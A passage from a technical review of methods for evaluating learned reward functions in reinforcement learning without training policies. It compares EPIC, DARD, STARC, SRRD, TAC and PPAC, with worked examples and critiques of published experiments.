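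EPIC is a pseudometric, so it is symmetric and obeys the triangle inequality, but two different rewards can have a distance of zero. The triangle inequality helps when a benchmark uses a stand-in for the reference reward. If the stand-in is within 0.05 of the reference and a learned reward is within 0.10 of the stand-in, the learned reward is within 0.15 of the reference. Establishing the 0.05 bound still requires some access to the reference.

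### What a small EPIC distance guarantees

Gleave and colleagues proved that a small distance limits regret. Let R be the reference reward and R̂ the learned one. In an environment with finitely many states and actions,

G_R(π*_R) − G_R(π*_R̂) ≤ 16 K ‖R‖₂ D_EPIC(R, R̂) / (1 − γ)

The left side is the regret of a policy that is optimal for the learned reward, and ‖R‖₂ measures the overall size of the reference. The constant K must be large enough that multiplying any transition's coverage probability by K gives at least the probability that either optimal policy makes that transition at any given time step. If a policy makes a transition with probability 0.5 at some step and its coverage probability is 0.001, K must be at least 500. If the coverage probability is zero, no K is large enough, and the theorem gives no bound on the regret.

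The bound depends on the environment's dynamics only through K, so it also applies to untested environments, as long as the coverage distribution includes the transitions that the optimal policies make there.

However, the bound is numerically very loose. In a deterministic grid with nine cells, five actions, a fixed starting cell and γ = 0.99, K is 405 if coverage is equal across all 9 × 5 × 9 = 405 combinations of state, action and next state. If rewards lie between −1 and 1 and ‖R‖₂ is 1, regret cannot exceed 200 anyway, so the bound is informative only for distances below about 0.0003. Restricting coverage to the 45 combinations that can occur raises this threshold to about 0.003, still far below the distances that Gleave and colleagues measured for learned rewards. The theorem is mainly useful for proving that regret goes to zero as the distance does.

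A large distance does not imply high regret. Gleave and colleagues describe an environment where the next state is random whatever the agent does. If the reward depends only on states, all policies have the same expected return, so no error in the learned reward can cause regret.

### EPIC in a gridworld and a maze

Path and Cliff are the two gridworld rewards whose optimal policies differ only if the agent can slip sideways. Gleave and colleagues found an EPIC distance of 0.27 between them, which is a false alarm for anyone who will only use the grid without slipping. The EPIC distance between another pair, Sparse and Dense, was exactly 0. Their values look very different, but they differ only by scaling and shaping.

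Gleave and colleagues also measured distances from the reference in PointMaze, using three coverage distributions. One came from a policy that acts at random, another from an expert, and the third from a mixture that switched between the two policies with a probability of 5% at each step.

| Reward | Random coverage | Expert coverage | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned from reward labels | 0.036 | 0.034 | 0.026 |
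| Learned from preferences | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 |
| AIRL, state only | 0.572 | 0.520 | 0.404 |
| AIRL, state and action | 0.776 | 0.930 | 0.894 |
| Mirage | 0.017 | below 0.001 | 0.397 |

The four learned rewards rank in the same order in every column. This order agrees with the retraining results, which were good for the first two rewards and poor for both AIRL rewards. The comparison may favour the first two, because Gleave and colleagues trained them on transitions from a coverage distribution, while AIRL learned from expert demonstrations.

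Gleave and colleagues designed a reward called Mirage to defeat these distances. It equals the reference everywhere except near one spot on the far side of the wall, where it gives more reward than the true goal does. A random policy rarely gets there and an expert almost never does, so with either coverage distribution Mirage appears closer to the reference than any of the learned rewards. Yet a policy trained on Mirage earned −30.4, compared with −5.19 for a policy trained on the reference. The mixture reveals the problem because its expert phases take the agent around the wall and its random phases take it off the direct route.

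This result is consistent with the regret bound. The optimal policy for Mirage goes to the false goal, so the theorem requires coverage there, and K would have to be enormous under random or expert coverage. But calculating K requires knowing where the optimal policies go, which usually means training them.

Gleave and colleagues reply that any method that treats the reward as a black box, including rollout evaluation, can test it only on the transitions sampled. That is true, but the methods sample different transitions. A training algorithm searches for places where the learned reward is high, and it found the false goal in this maze. A fixed coverage distribution includes such a place only by luck or good planning. The mixture worked because the maze was small enough for a little random wandering to reach the false goal. In a larger environment, a researcher could add transitions from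 a policy trained on the learned reward, but training that policy would use up much of the computing time saved.

### Impossible transitions and DARD

EPIC's canonical form pairs states at random, so it uses rewards for transitions that cannot happen. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a home robot teleporting across a room. This is harmless when the reward is written as a formula, because the formula gives consistent values for any pair of states. But a neural network trained only on real transitions may give arbitrary values for impossible ones. These values enter every average in the canonical form, so they also distort the canonical values of ordinary transitions.

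Wulfe and colleagues proposed the Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance, or DARD, which draws next states from a model of the environment:

C_T(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, U, Z) − R(s, U, Y) − γR(Y, U, Z)]

Here Y is a state that can follow s after the random action U, and Z is one that can follow s′. Shaping still cancels, and the Pearson distance is calculated as before. The last term remains slightly unrealistic because Z is a state that can follow s′, not necessarily Y. Suppose an agent on a line can stay put or move one step either way. For a move from position 5 to position 6, Y is 4, 5 or 6 and Z is 5, 6 or 7, so the last term may include the reward for a jump from 4 to 7. EPIC could include a jump from one end of the line to the other.

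Wulfe and colleagues tested both distances in Reacher, a simulated robot arm that has to touch a target. They trained a separate policy on each reward function and scored each policy with the reference reward. The policy trained on the reference reward scored 82.4.

| Reward | EPIC, random coverage | EPIC, expert coverage | DARD, random coverage | DARD, expert coverage | Policy's return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
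| Reference with shaping, but noise on impossible transitions | 0.529 | 0.221 | 0 | 0 | 83.4 |
| Regression on shuffled transitions | 0.027 | 0.061 | 0.031 | 0.130 | 80.4 |
| Regression | 0.182 | 0.175 | 0.050 | 0.184 | 82.3 |
| Preferences | 0.165 | 0.170 | 0.064 | 0.251 | 32.8 |

The first reward is equivalent to the reference on every transition that can happen, and it trains an equally good policy, but EPIC places it far away because EPIC also uses transitions that cannot happen. The two regression rewards, networks fitted to reward labels, confirm this explanation. For one of them, Wulfe and colleagues shuffled actions and next states in the training data, so the network was trained on the same kinds of impossible transition that EPIC uses. Under random coverage, its EPIC distance was 0.027, against 0.182 for the network trained on real transitions, although policies trained on the two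 rewards scored about the same.

EPIC also places the preference reward closer to the reference than the ordinary regression reward, although the preference reward's policy scored 32.8 and the regression reward's scored 82.3. The difference in distance is small compared with the uncertainty. Under random coverage it is 0.017, with standard errors of 0.011 and 0.004 over five runs, and under expert coverage it is 0.005, with standard errors of 0.005 and 0.006. These results suggest that EPIC could not distinguish the good reward from the bad one. DARD ranked the two rewards correctly under both coverage distributions, by a margin well beyond its standard errors. But its distances of 0.050 and 0.064 give little idea of how different the two policies would be.

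In Bouncing Balls, where the agent has to reach a goal without hitting moving balls, the regression reward had an EPIC distance of 0.690, close to the value for unrelated rewards. A policy trained on it still did better than one trained on the reference reward, probably because Wulfe and colleagues fitted the network to a shaped version of the reference. They deliberately gave the network inputs, such as the squared distance between the two states, that become extreme for impossible jumps. The experiment therefore shows that EPIC can fail badly with learned rewards, but not how often it does.

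DARD can be too sensitive to small errors because it compares each reward with those of nearby transitions, which in some environments are almost the same. Suppose the reference reward is minus the distance to the goal, and one step changes the distance by 0.01. If rewards range from 0 to −10 across the environment, an error of 0.02 in the learned reward hardly matters. But after DARD subtracts the nearby averages, only differences of about 0.01 remain, so the error is larger than the signal.

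Wulfe and colleagues found this in PointMaze. For a regression reward under random coverage, the DARD distance was 0.195 and the EPIC distance was 0.015. When they made each time step five times longer to make neighbouring transitions differ more, the DARD distance fell to 0.016 and the EPIC distance to 0.006. For the same reason, they had already lengthened the time steps in Reacher and added a bonus for reaching the goal, so the Reacher results come from a task adapted to suit DARD. PointMaze suits EPIC because its reference reward doesn't depend on the next state and networks trained on it tend not to either, so impossible jumps have little effect.

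DARD also needs a model of the environment's dynamics. Wulfe and colleagues repeated their tests with learned models, and most distances barely changed. The exception was Reacher under expert coverage, where small errors in the predicted states made the rewards look closer than they were. For example, the regression reward's distance fell from 0.184 to 0.143.

### STARC: upper and lower bounds on regret

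DARD was published without a regret bound, and EPIC's bound holds in only one direction. In 2023, Skalse, Gleave and colleagues looked for distances that bound regret from both above and below. They call these STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison) metrics and build them in three steps.

1. Canonicalise: convert each reward R to a form c(R) that is the same for all rewards that differ only by potential shaping and S′-redistribution.
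2. Normalise: divide c(R) by a measure of its size, such as the square root of the sum of its squared values, to remove the scale. A canonical form that is zero everywhere stays as it is.
3. Measure: take an ordinary distance between the two results.

EPIC fits this pattern too, because its Pearson distance equals half the distance between the two normalised canonical forms, but its canonical form removes only potential shaping. One that removes both is Value-Adjusted Levelling, or VAL:

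c(R)(s, a, s′) = E[R(s, a, Y) − V(s) + γV(Y)]

Y is drawn from the states that can follow s after action a, and V(s) is the average return from s under some fixed policy, such as one that acts at random. Averaging over possible next states removes S′-redistribution and makes the rewards of impossible transitions irrelevant. V removes the potential because shaping with Φ lowers V(s) by exactly Φ(s).

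In the example with states A and B, a random policy has an average return of 5 from either state under R. Under the shaped copy, it has an average return of 5 from A and 3 from B. For the move from A to B under the copy, VAL gives 2.8 − 5 + 0.9 × 3 = 0.5, the same as EPIC. The other three values also agree.

For any STARC metric d, two theorems hold in a finite environment. Suppose that the learned reward R̂ rates policy π₂ at least as highly as π₁. Then

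G_R(π₁) − G_R(π₂) ≤ U · (max G_R − min G_R) · d(R, R̂)

where the maximum and minimum are the best and worst returns that any policy can earn under the reference. The theorem therefore limits the share of the available return that an agent can lose by moving from π₁ to π₂ because the learned reward recommends it. The policies need not be optimal. The second theorem states that there is always some such pair for which the loss is at least L · (max G_R − min G_R) · d(R, R̂). A small distance is therefore both sufficient and necessary for a small worst-case loss, and a distance of zero means that the two rewards order all policies alike.

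Geometry helps explain why both bounds hold. A policy's return is the sum of the rewards of all transitions, weighted by how often and how early the policy makes each one. A reward function therefore acts as a direction in the space of these weights, and policies further along it have higher returns. Canonicalising removes the parts of the direction that do not affect how policies compare, and normalising removes its length. Only the angle between the two directions remains, and a larger angle allows for a policy with a high return under one reward function and a low return under the other.

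The lower bound is consistent with the example of random next states, where no reward error matters, because STARC metrics take the dynamics into account. In that environment, every reward that depends only on states has a canonical form of zero, so the distance between any two of them is zero.

Skalse and colleagues object that EPIC's bound compares regret with the overall size of the reference reward, which can be large even when policies hardly differ in return. Suppose the size is 100, the worst policy earns 1,000 and the best earns 1,001. A regret of 1 is small relative to 100, but it is the entire difference between the best and worst policies. They prove that EPIC gives no upper bound on regret as a share of that difference, and no lower bound at all. They also show that DARD can be positive for two rewards that order all policies alike, because its last term can include impossible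 transitions.

These are sound reasons to prefer STARC metrics when the environment is fixed and known. However, the constants U and L in their guarantees depend on the environment and the chosen metric, so a distance of 0.1 does not correspond to any particular loss. Skalse and colleagues prove that all STARC metrics agree up to constant factors, and describe their result as "essentially a complete answer" to the question of how to measure reward distance. But the choice of metric can still change which of two learned rewards appears closer to the reference.

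Their experiments show how much these choices matter. They generated random environments with 32 states and four actions, and compared 49,152 pairs of random rewards. For each of 223 measures, they calculated the correlation between the distance separating the two rewards in a pair and the regret from optimising one instead of the other.

| Canonical form | Size and distance measured by | Correlation with regret |
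|---|---|---|
| EPIC | squared values (L₂) | 0.778 |
| DARD | squared values (L₂) | 0.782 |
| VAL | squared values (L₂) | 0.856 |
| VAL | absolute values (L₁) | 0.873 |

VAL did better than EPIC's canonical form in 40 of the 42 combinations of the other two steps. A poor combination could ruin the result. EPIC's canonical form had a correlation of only 0.052 when size and distance were both based on the largest single value.

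This is good evidence for VAL in small environments with random transitions, where S′-redistribution matters. It is weaker evidence for VAL on learned rewards, because the rewards in this experiment were random numbers. No network was extrapolating to transitions outside its training data, so the problem that led to DARD could not arise.

The only larger test, in Reacher, was less encouraging. Skalse and colleagues estimated VAL distances between the reference and four hand-written rewards, on a scale from 0 (equivalent) to 2 (opposite). The estimates were 0.90 for a shaped copy, 1.26 for a reward with a second target, 1.38 for a random reward and 1.71 for the negated reference. The order is right, but the shaped copy should be at 0 and the negated reference at 2. The researchers suggest that the estimate adds up absolute values, so noise in the samples can only increase it. When an equivalent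 reward is estimated at 0.90, it is hard to recognise a good learned reward that contains small errors.

### When the data covers few transitions

VAL requires V, the average return from each state, for every reward in the comparison. In a large environment, this means training another neural network. Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025) object in *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* that this can take about as much computation as the policy training that direct comparison is supposed to avoid. The objection has some merit, although estimating returns for one fixed policy is usually easier than finding a good policy, and the same random policy can be used for every reward.

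Their main concern is that researchers sometimes have only a log of transitions and rewards, with no function that they can evaluate on other transitions. A 10 × 10 grid has at least 10,000 combinations of state, action and next state, but an agent that moves one cell at a time can make fewer than 400 of them. A log of its moves therefore lacks most of the terms in EPIC's averages.

Nyanhongo and colleagues illustrate the effect with eight states and a constant reward to which they add random potentials. The canonical value should always be 0, and it was when the sample included all transitions. Its standard deviation across 1,000 simulations was 2.84 with about a third of the transitions missing and 7.36 with about 77% missing.

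Their alternative is the Sparsity Resilient Reward Distance, or SRRD. It adds four terms to the canonical form so that most of the averages use transitions the data is likely to contain:

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, U, X₁) − R(s, U, X₂) − γR(X₃, U, X₄) + γ²R(X₁, U, X₅) − γR(X₂, U, X₆) + γR(X₃, U, X₆) − γ²R(X₄, U, X₅)]

X₁ follows s′, X₂ follows s, X₅ follows X₁, and X₆ follows X₂. X₃ is any starting state in the sample, and X₄ is a state that follows it. All the potentials cancel. Only the last two terms pair states that may not follow each other, and some of those pairs do occur in the data.

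Nyanhongo and colleagues prove upper bounds on the shaping that remains when transitions are missing. Relative to the size of the canonical reward, SRRD's bound is half of DARD's and a third of EPIC's. Part of this advantage comes from defining relative error by dividing by the number of terms in the canonical form, which is eight for SRRD and four for the others.

The experiments are more persuasive. In a 20 × 20 grid and a simplified Bouncing Balls, Nyanhongo and colleagues drew separate samples from a reward and a shaped copy, so the correct distance was 0. As they added data, the SRRD distance approached 0 fastest, followed by DARD and then EPIC. When the agent could move only to neighbouring cells, the samples never covered more than 10% of all combinations, and EPIC did barely better than a Pearson distance on the raw rewards.

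A measure that always returned 0 would pass this test, so SRRD also needs to distinguish between different rewards. Nyanhongo and colleagues used each distance to identify which agent a reward came from, by finding the most similar rewards with known origins. Across seven domains and four kinds of reward, SRRD was significantly more accurate than EPIC in 22 of 28 cases and more accurate than DARD in 24. In the combat game StarCraft II, with game scores as rewards, its accuracy was 76.5%, compared with 67.4% for EPIC and 69.5% for DARD. The experiment did not measure regret, so it does not show how well SRRD predicts it.

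Benchmarks rarely have this problem in full. The reference is a formula and the learned reward is usually a network, so researchers can evaluate both on any transition. SRRD is more relevant to data from hospitals or sport, where rewards may exist only for the recorded events.

### Fixed or changing dynamics

The choice between these distances depends largely on where people will use the reward. Wulfe and colleagues recommend DARD when the dynamics are unlikely to change much between learning and use, as in many physical settings. Skalse and colleagues do not regard dependence on the dynamics as a meaningful limitation. VAL needs only samples of transitions, and one can take these from a new environment when evaluating a reward for it.

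This answer works if the new environment is known. A team that publishes a reward for others to use cannot sample from environments it has never seen, and EPIC was designed for that situation. In PointMaze, the distances that Gleave and colleagues measured in the original maze still separated the good rewards from the bad ones after the wall moved.

But a learned reward is unreliable on transitions far from its training data, whichever distance one chooses. EPIC includes such transitions, so it measures a real disagreement with the reference, which could matter if they became possible. Some might, such as moving through the place where a wall used to stand, but others, such as teleporting across a room, never will. EPIC's canonical form weights both kinds equally if the states involved are equally common.

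A small EPIC distance with broad coverage is therefore strong evidence in favour of a learned reward, while a large one is ambiguous. Computing DARD on the same transitions helps to interpret a large EPIC distance. If DARD is close to zero, as with the Reacher reward that had noise only on impossible transitions, the two rewards disagree on transitions that cannot occur under the current dynamics. If DARD is also large, the learned reward is probably wrong about ordinary behaviour, unless neighbouring transitions have such similar rewards that DARD is mostly measuring noise.

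A team that expects particular changes can also compute DARD or a STARC metric for each plausible version of the environment, such as several positions of the wall, and report the largest distance. This tests the reward on changes that could happen and leaves out teleportation. The team must still anticipate the right changes and choose transitions that would expose a reward like Mirage.

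## Third view: compare how the two rewards rank behaviour

Measuring the distance between a learned reward and a reference requires a reference that can be evaluated on any transition, and outside benchmarks there usually isn't one. But a person who can't write a reward function for good driving can still watch two drives and pick the better one. A set of such choices is enough to check a learned reward, by adding up its rewards along each drive and seeing whether the preferred drive has the higher return. In a benchmark, the reference reward can be used to choose the preferred drive instead.

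This check needs recorded trajectories but no policy training, and like EPIC it is unaffected by the scale of the reward. Errors that cancel out over a trajectory don't affect it either. If the learned reward for placing a cup arrives one step late, a step-by-step comparison shows two errors, but the return hardly changes.

### Accuracy, correlation and Kendall's tau

Preference accuracy is the share of trajectory pairs in which the learned reward gives a higher return to the trajectory that the person prefers or the reference ranks higher. Random guessing is right for about half of the pairs.

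Episode return correlation is the Pearson correlation between the returns under the two rewards over a set of episodes, so it depends on the sizes of the returns as well as their order. Gleave and colleagues used it as a baseline for EPIC and converted it to a Pearson distance in the same way.

Kendall's tau counts pairs, as accuracy does, but subtracts the pairs in the wrong order from those in the right order. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, based their Trajectory Alignment Coefficient (TAC) on tau-b, a version that allows for ties:

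TAC = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X₀)(P + Q + Y₀))

P is the number of pairs in the right order, and Q is the number in the wrong order. X₀ is the number of pairs tied only under the learned reward, and Y₀ is the number tied only in the person's or reference's ranking. A TAC of 1 means full agreement, and −1 means a complete reversal.

Suppose a robot arm makes four attempts to put a cup on a shelf, and two learned rewards score them.

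| Attempt | Reference return | Learned reward 1 | Learned reward 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places the cup | 10 | 7 | 9 |
| Drops it beside the shelf | 6 | 9 | 7 |
| Only touches the cup | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Never moves | 0 | 1 | 3 |

Four attempts make six pairs. Each learned reward ranks five correctly, so both have an accuracy of 5/6, or 0.83, and a tau of (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. Without ties, tau is twice the accuracy minus one, so the two measures contain the same information. If learned reward 1 gave the last two attempts equal returns, one correct pair would become a tie and TAC would be (4 − 1)/√(5 × 6), or 0.55.

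The two rewards have the same tau, but an agent choosing among these four attempts would drop the cup under learned reward 1 (a regret of 4) and place it under learned reward 2 (a regret of 0). Return correlation is higher for the better reward, at 0.91 against 0.82, but only because the reference returns of the top two attempts are further apart than those of the bottom two, so swapping the top two lowers the correlation more.

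### Random starting states break return correlation

Over a long episode, potential shaping changes the return by −Φ(s₀), so if every episode starts in the same state, the correlation between returns stays the same. Gleave and colleagues point out that if starting states vary, shaping can push the correlation distance to almost any value.

In the following example, two episodes start in state X and two in state Y. For each starting state, the learned reward gives the wrong episode the higher return. The last two columns show the returns after shaping both rewards with a potential of −10 at X and 0 elsewhere, which adds 10 to every return from X.

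| Episode | Start | Reference | Learned | Reference, shaped | Learned, shaped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | X | 1 | 0 | 11 | 10 |
| 2 | X | 0 | 1 | 10 | 11 |
| 3 | Y | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | Y | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Before shaping, the correlation is −1 and the distance is 1. After shaping, the correlation is 0.98 and the distance is 0.10, although the learned reward still prefers the wrong episode from both states. A larger potential brings the distance as close to 0 as one likes. The opposite is also possible. If two rewards are identical, shaping one with −10 at X and the other with +10 raises their distance from 0 to 0.995. (Gleave and colleagues print slightly different potentials. Their first choice gives X and Y the same value, which changes nothing if these are the only starting states.)

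The problem also appears in ordinary benchmarks. In PointMass, where starting states are random, the return-correlation distance between two equivalent rewards was 0.56.

Comparing only episodes with the same start avoids this. Muslimani and colleagues prove that, with an infinite horizon, potential shaping never changes TAC if and only if the two members of each pair share a distribution of starting states. Different pairs can have different starts. In the table, comparing episode 1 with 2 and episode 3 with 4 gives a TAC of −1 both before and after shaping. Before computing return correlation, a researcher with several episodes from each start could subtract the average return for that start from each episode's return. Episodes that end early still need a potential of zero in their terminal states.

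### The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in use

A reward can rank single trajectories correctly and still get the differences between their returns badly wrong. TAC can detect this because it also accepts gambles, which are probability distributions over trajectories. In an example from Muslimani and colleagues, a reward gives a return of 10 for a safe drive, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. A person would rank them the same way, so TAC is 1. A gamble with a 90% chance of the safe drive and a 10% chance of the crash has an average return of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, so the reward ranks it above staying parked, but a person would probably rather stay parked. With the gamble included, one of the six pairs is in the wrong order and TAC drops to 0.67. The return for a crash would have to be below −90 to correct the order.

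Muslimani and colleagues designed TAC to help people choose between reward functions, and tested it with 11 reinforcement learning practitioners. The task, Hungry-Thirsty, is a 4 × 4 grid with food and water in its corners, where the agent should avoid hunger for as many of 200 steps as possible. Participants saw 12 trajectories ranked by a supposed domain expert, then chose between pairs of hand-written rewards. With only the rewards, they picked the one that trained better policies 65% of the time. This rose to 93% when they also saw each reward's TAC, and to 95% when they saw both TAC and a plot of the rankings. Average workload ratings, on a scale from 1 to 7, fell from 3.19 with only the rewards to 1.96 with TAC and 1.83 with both TAC and the plot.

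The study shows that people can make good use of the number, but it provides little evidence about human judgement, because the researchers ranked the trajectories by the number of steps without hunger instead of asking a human expert. They scored the trained policies the same way. The choices were also easy. In 11 of the 12 pairs, policies trained on the worse reward averaged fewer than two steps without hunger, compared with about 30 to 52 for those trained on the better one.

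They also checked whether 12 trajectories are enough. They computed TAC for 54 rewards on small samples and on a set of 1,200 trajectories, then compared the two rankings of the rewards with Kendall's tau. The average tau was 0.83 for samples of 12, 0.93 for 25 and 0.98 for 100. Ignoring ties, 0.83 means that the two rankings order about one pair of rewards in 12 differently. A sample of 12 is accurate enough to reject a useless reward, but not to choose between two good ones.

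Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, used real human preferences. One of the researchers compared 148 pairs of clips from Lunar Lander, a game in which a craft has to land between two flags. Eleven other practitioners then tuned the eight weights of a reward function to fit these preferences. All 11 could see the clips' returns, and six could also see TAC. Policies trained on the final rewards touched down on the landing pad in 63% of attempts for the six who saw TAC and 20% for the other five.

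The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.042, one-sided), but it depends on very few people. With five participants, an average of 0.20 and a standard error of 0.20 can only mean that one person's reward worked practically every time and the other four almost never did. If a second person's reward had worked equally well, that group's average would have doubled.

The same researchers also trained rewards to maximise agreement directly. TAC changes in jumps, which gradient-based training can't use, so they replaced it with a smooth approximation, the average over all pairs of

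y · tanh(α(G(τ¹) − G(τ²)))

Here G is the return under the learned reward, y is 1 if the person preferred τ¹ and −1 if they preferred τ², and a larger α brings the average closer to TAC. The researchers trained rewards on human ratings in two simulated robotics tasks, then trained policies on those rewards. In Hopper, the policies earned 1,011 on average under the reference reward, against 2,540 for policies trained on the reference itself. In Reacher, they earned −23.3 against −3.5. Policies trained on rewards learned with the usual cross-entropy loss did no better, earning 991 and −30.6. The raters may have wanted something other than what the reference rewards, so the loss may not explain the whole gap. But training a reward to agree with people's rankings was clearly not enough to match the reference here.

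### The Policy Preference Alignment Coefficient

If every preferred trajectory comes from an expert and every rejected one from a much weaker policy, almost any sensible reward will order all the pairs correctly, so TAC is 1 for good and mediocre rewards alike. *Reward Model Evaluation via Automatically-Ranked Policy Alignment* (Wang, Ou et al., AAAI 2026) introduces the Policy Preference Alignment Coefficient (PPAC), which uses a chain of intermediate policies between the expert and the weak policy.

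1. From the preferred trajectories, estimate Q(s, a), the return from taking action a in state s and then behaving like the expert. An existing imitation algorithm, SPOIL, does this without knowing the reward.
2. Train a policy to imitate the rejected trajectories. This is the bottom of the chain.
3. Improve the policy repeatedly. Each update multiplies the probability of every action by exp(Q(s, a)/α) and rescales the results to add up to 1, so actions with higher expert values become more likely.
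4. Keep K policies that are roughly evenly spaced in estimated value.
5. Run each policy from the starting states in the data and rank the policies by their average return under the reward being tested. Compare this ranking with the order of the chain using Spearman's correlation, which is the Pearson correlation of the ranks, and average over the starting states.

With five policies, a learned reward that swaps two neighbours in the ranking has a Spearman correlation of 0.9, and one that swaps the best and the worst has −0.6. Building the chain of policies takes some training, but the same chain can be used to evaluate every reward.

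The method depends most on the assumption that the preferred trajectories come from a single expert whose policy is optimal under the unknown reward. It also assumes that the rejected trajectories come from a single other policy. Much preference data doesn't meet these assumptions. Christiano and colleagues, for example, collected clips from a policy that was still learning, so the winner of an early comparison could be worse than the loser of a later one. A chain built from such data might not lead to good behaviour, and the correct reward could get a low score for ranking the chain's policies correctly.

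An exact update can lower the true return, although Wang and colleagues state that each one raises it from every state. This can happen because Q measures the return when the expert takes over after one action. Suppose an agent can leave for a reward of 5 or enter a room where a careful action earns 10 and a careless one earns nothing. The starting policy enters half the time and is careful in the room 1% of the time, so it averages 2.55. An expert would earn 10 in the room, so the updates make entering more likely before the policy has learned to be careful there. If α is set so that each update doubles the odds of entering, each update also quadruples the odds of being careful. The next three policies then average 1.93, 2.11 and 4.05, so the first two do worse than the starting policy.

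The paper's experiments used two tasks, DoorKey, where the agent has to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal, and HalfCheetah. The chains in these experiments seem to have been close to the right order, since the reference reward scored almost 1 on them.

| Reward | TAC, both tasks | PPAC, DoorKey | PPAC, HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Reference with potential shaping | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
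| Small bonus for a second goal | 1.00 | 0.64 | 0.75 |
| Large bonus for a second goal | 1.00 | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| Constant (DoorKey) or random (HalfCheetah) | −1.00 | −0.94 | −0.93 |

Unlike TAC, PPAC separates the rewards with a second goal from the reference. However, Wang and colleagues designed these rewards to be worse and assumed their order of quality. If the small bonus leaves the best policy unchanged, a TAC of 1 is the fairer score for someone who only wants that policy. The data also put TAC at a disadvantage, since every pair compared a finished expert with a half-trained policy, whereas Muslimani and colleagues recommend using trajectories with many kinds of behaviour.

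The bottom row is odd, because an uninformative reward should score about 0. In DoorKey, episodes end at the goal, so a positive constant reward favours slower policies, and a negative one would probably score close to 1. Wang and colleagues' proof that adding a constant doesn't affect PPAC cannot hold where episodes differ in length. Episode length probably doesn't explain the HalfCheetah result, because episodes there normally have the same length. A single random reward may happen to rise or fall as the policies improve, so testing many would be more informative.

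### Rankings as the only test

In *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026) judge learned rewards by TAC alone. In their method, EARS, a language model proposes features for a reward function, and the weights come from comparisons between imagined trajectories. They tested it on simulations of pandemic lockdowns, insulin dosing and motorway traffic. They trained a policy on each reference reward, collected 500 trajectories from saved checkpoints and used these to compute the TAC between the learned reward and the reference. With 2,000 noisy simulated preferences, EARS scored 0.73 and 0.94 on two reference rewards for the pandemic and 0.74 and 0.71 on two for insulin.

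They give several reasons for not scoring trained policies. Training takes a lot of computation in these environments, where an insulin episode lasts 5,760 steps, and finding an optimal policy is intractable. TAC covers the whole ranking, whereas a trained policy shows only which behaviour the reward ranks highest. They also want a reward that agrees with the reference, whether or not it is easy to train on.

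The last reason is sound but limited. A success signal may rank attempts correctly and still be too sparse to learn from, in which case a low policy score would be misleading. Comparing the whole ranking also helps anyone who will reuse the reward after the best option becomes unavailable. The argument that training policies takes too much computation is weaker, because the researchers had already trained policies on the reference rewards to collect their trajectories. A few more runs on learned rewards, perhaps only in the pandemic simulator with its 192-step episodes, would have shown whether a TAC of 0.73 is good enough for training a policy.

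A learned reward with a high TAC might still rank a bad trajectory first, because an average over all pairs gives little weight to the top of the ranking. The 500 trajectories form 124,750 pairs. Suppose a learned reward ranks the trajectories correctly, except that it puts the worst one first. Only 499 pairs are in the wrong order, so TAC is still 0.992, but an agent using this reward to choose from the set would pick the worst trajectory.

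An optimiser can also find behaviour outside the set. The checkpoints show how a policy behaves as it learns from the reference, from clumsy to skilled, but not how a policy would behave if it exploited a mistake in the learned reward. This omission can make the comparison misleading. On expert episodes, Gleave and colleagues measured a return-correlation distance from the reference of less than 0.00001 for Mirage, the maze reward with a false goal behind the wall, and 0.360 for a reward learned from preferences. Yet the preference reward trained a good policy and Mirage trained a useless one. On episodes that mixed expert and random behaviour, the distances ranked the two rewards correctly, at 0.166 for Mirage and 0.020 for the preference reward.

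Another problem with the EARS scores is that information from the test set reached the learned reward. The reference reward cannot score imagined trajectories, so Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues fitted a substitute to its ranking of the 500 test trajectories and used that substitute to label the training pairs, although they write that they used the 500 solely for evaluation. Their experiments with a language model as the labeller don't have this leak. In those, EARS scored 0.85 and 0.89 on insulin from a realistic description of the goals, but about zero on one of the traffic rewards.

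Other researchers report rankings together with measures that focus on the top. *FOUNDER* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) derives rewards from text or video descriptions of a task. The researchers evaluated these rewards on episodes stored during policy training, which can include behaviour that the learned rewards encouraged. Besides rank correlation, they report Regret@1, the loss from choosing the episode that the learned reward ranks first. They also use the reward to classify episodes as successes or failures. Precision is the share of episodes classified as successes that are real successes, and recall is the share of real successes that are classified as such. The averages below cover seven simulated locomotion tasks and include WM-CLIP, a rival method.

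| Reward | Rank correlation | Regret@1 | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FOUNDER | 0.54 | 0.07 | 1.00 | 0.47 |
| WM-CLIP | 0.40 | 0.26 | 0.61 | 0.69 |

FOUNDER's reward misses more than half of the real successes, which helps explain its modest correlation, but it never labels a failure as a success. The researchers argue that precision matters more than recall, because a policy will learn to repeat any failure that the reward scores too highly. In a benchmark, Regret@1 needs only the returns already used for tau.

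## Does agreement with the reference predict the trained policy?

Distances and rankings let researchers evaluate a learned reward without training a policy, but only if they predict how well a policy trained on that reward would do. The EPIC regret bound is partly reassuring, because regret must go to zero as the distance does. It doesn't establish how small the distance has to be in practice, or what happens when training stops well short of the optimal policy.

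### Low error with high regret

Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025), in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, studied how far a small error limits regret. In their model, a learned reward R̂ comes from data with a distribution D over pairs of states and actions, and an agent then follows an optimal policy for R̂. The error is the average difference from the reference R on the same data, as a share of the range of R:

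error = E[|R̂(s, a) − R(s, a)|] / (max R − min R)

They also divide regret by the gap between the best and worst possible returns, so it runs from 0 to 1. A data distribution is safe for an error ε and a regret limit L if every learned reward with an error of at most ε leads to a regret below L.

Their first result is reassuring. If D gives every state-action pair some probability, a low enough error always makes it safe. It is enough that

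ε < (1 − γ)/√2 · (range of returns / range of rewards) · min D(s, a) · L

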